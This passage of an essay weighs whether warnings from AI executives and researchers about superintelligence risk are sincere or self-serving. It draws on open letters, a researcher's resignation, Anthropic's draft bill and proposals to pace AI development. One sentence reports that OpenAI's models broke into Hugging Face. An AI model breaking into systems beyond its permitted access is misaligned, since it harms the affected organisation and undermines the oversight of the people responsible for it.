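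In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 pause letter, published a statement that is a better test of sincerity because it made a real demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in." The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* listed Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It did not list Altman, Hassabis or Amodei among the prominent names. Academics who had signed the 2023 statement were willing to sign this one, which asked for much more, and that is evidence that they were sincere.

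The company heads' absence is harder to interpret. Either commercial interest or a belief that a ban is a mistake would explain it. Amodei has since written that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed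 the letter.

Company heads have been readier to sign the calls that would cost them little.

| Public call | What it asked for | Company heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Elon Musk, but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | A global priority, with no specific measure | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until conditions are met | None of those three among the names in The Decoder |
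| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for a possible later slowdown | Amodei |

Ordinary employees are a different case. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The anonymous ones could not have been after fame, but they also risked little, and some may own shares in their employers. The signatories were also a small minority of staff. A count quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, using staff totals from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind.

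Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, went further on 8 September, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press but expressed them in private. If so, their behaviour is the opposite of what the publicity explanation predicts, because people who are exaggerating to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues.

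Coxon's account of this was hearsay, but colleagues still at Anthropic supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before they would have vested. Researchers who had earlier left Google over safety had presumably kept their shares. Coxon's sacrifice was only partial, because he still held shares in OpenAI.

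Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people nevertheless took Hubinger's post for a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The news site Zeteo doubted that employees who spoke of burning their shares for humanity's sake would do it once the listing brought in billions. But telling investors that the company cannot control what it is trying to build would be strange marketing. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. If even statements that invite a ban on the product can be explained as publicity, it is hard to say what would count against that explanation.

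The capture explanation has more recent support. In October 2026, Politico published a draft law on AI safety that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws and let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results.

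Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft bill read like business interests winning over safety. He argued that it was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some of its newer ideas were not ready to be put into law. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the text.

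A month later, Amodei (2026) asked for stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a legal limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. The limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Anthropic was already applying a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

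Hashim and Sacks had opposite worries. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft would protect the company from strong rules, whereas a charge of capture against Amodei's November plan implies that strong rules would protect it from competitors. That charge is plausible for the audits and evaluators, because their cost would weigh more on a small company. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, though a delay that applied to everyone might also help the leader stay ahead. The plan therefore fits both capture and sincere concern, and a mixture of the two may be the most likely explanation.

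In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject that September, Karpf (2026) raised an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf argued that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and that an industry in that position should not police itself. The objection concerns who should write the rules and leaves open whether they are needed.

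### Whether motives matter

A warning can be true whatever the motive for giving it, but the motive can change how much a listener learns from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is serious. One expert would sign a warning with 90 percent probability if the risk were serious and 30 percent if it were not. That expert's signature should raise the reader's estimate to 25 percent. Suppose an executive, by contrast, would sign with 90 percent probability either way, because it is good for business. The executive's signature is no evidence about the risk, so the reader's estimate should stay at 10 percent.

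Coxon's lost shares suggest that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right. The size of his audience doesn't show that he was right either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, explained such surges with the "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Both true and false claims can spread this way. Something similar may apply to the CAIS list. If some people signed because Hinton and Bengio had, the hundreds of signatures represent a smaller number of independent judgements.

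Karl von Wendt wanted people to discuss the concrete arguments and facts for and against an existential risk from uncontrollable AI, and to leave motives out of the debate. In the interview, he said he understood why people distrusted Musk or Altman, since both were doing all they could to bring about the risks they warned of and might be speaking out of business calculation or self-importance. But many respected scientists had given the same warning, and he thought it arrogant of Lobo to call them useful idiots.

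That is the right approach when there are arguments and facts to examine, as there are for much of the case for loss of control. The best answer to von Wendt is that the CAIS statement was only testimony. He used it as testimony himself when he cited the 200 scientists and their Turing Awards, so he cannot object when others ask about the signatories' interests.

Asking about motives is also still fair where outsiders cannot check the facts. Only company staff know what their unreleased models do in internal tests, or what senior researchers say in private. For claims about such things, it matters that Coxon gave up shares and that Hubinger's employer was about to sell some. The public would have to take less on trust if evaluators had the same access as employees. Amodei has proposed such evaluators for every leading company, and Anthropic has begun to admit them.
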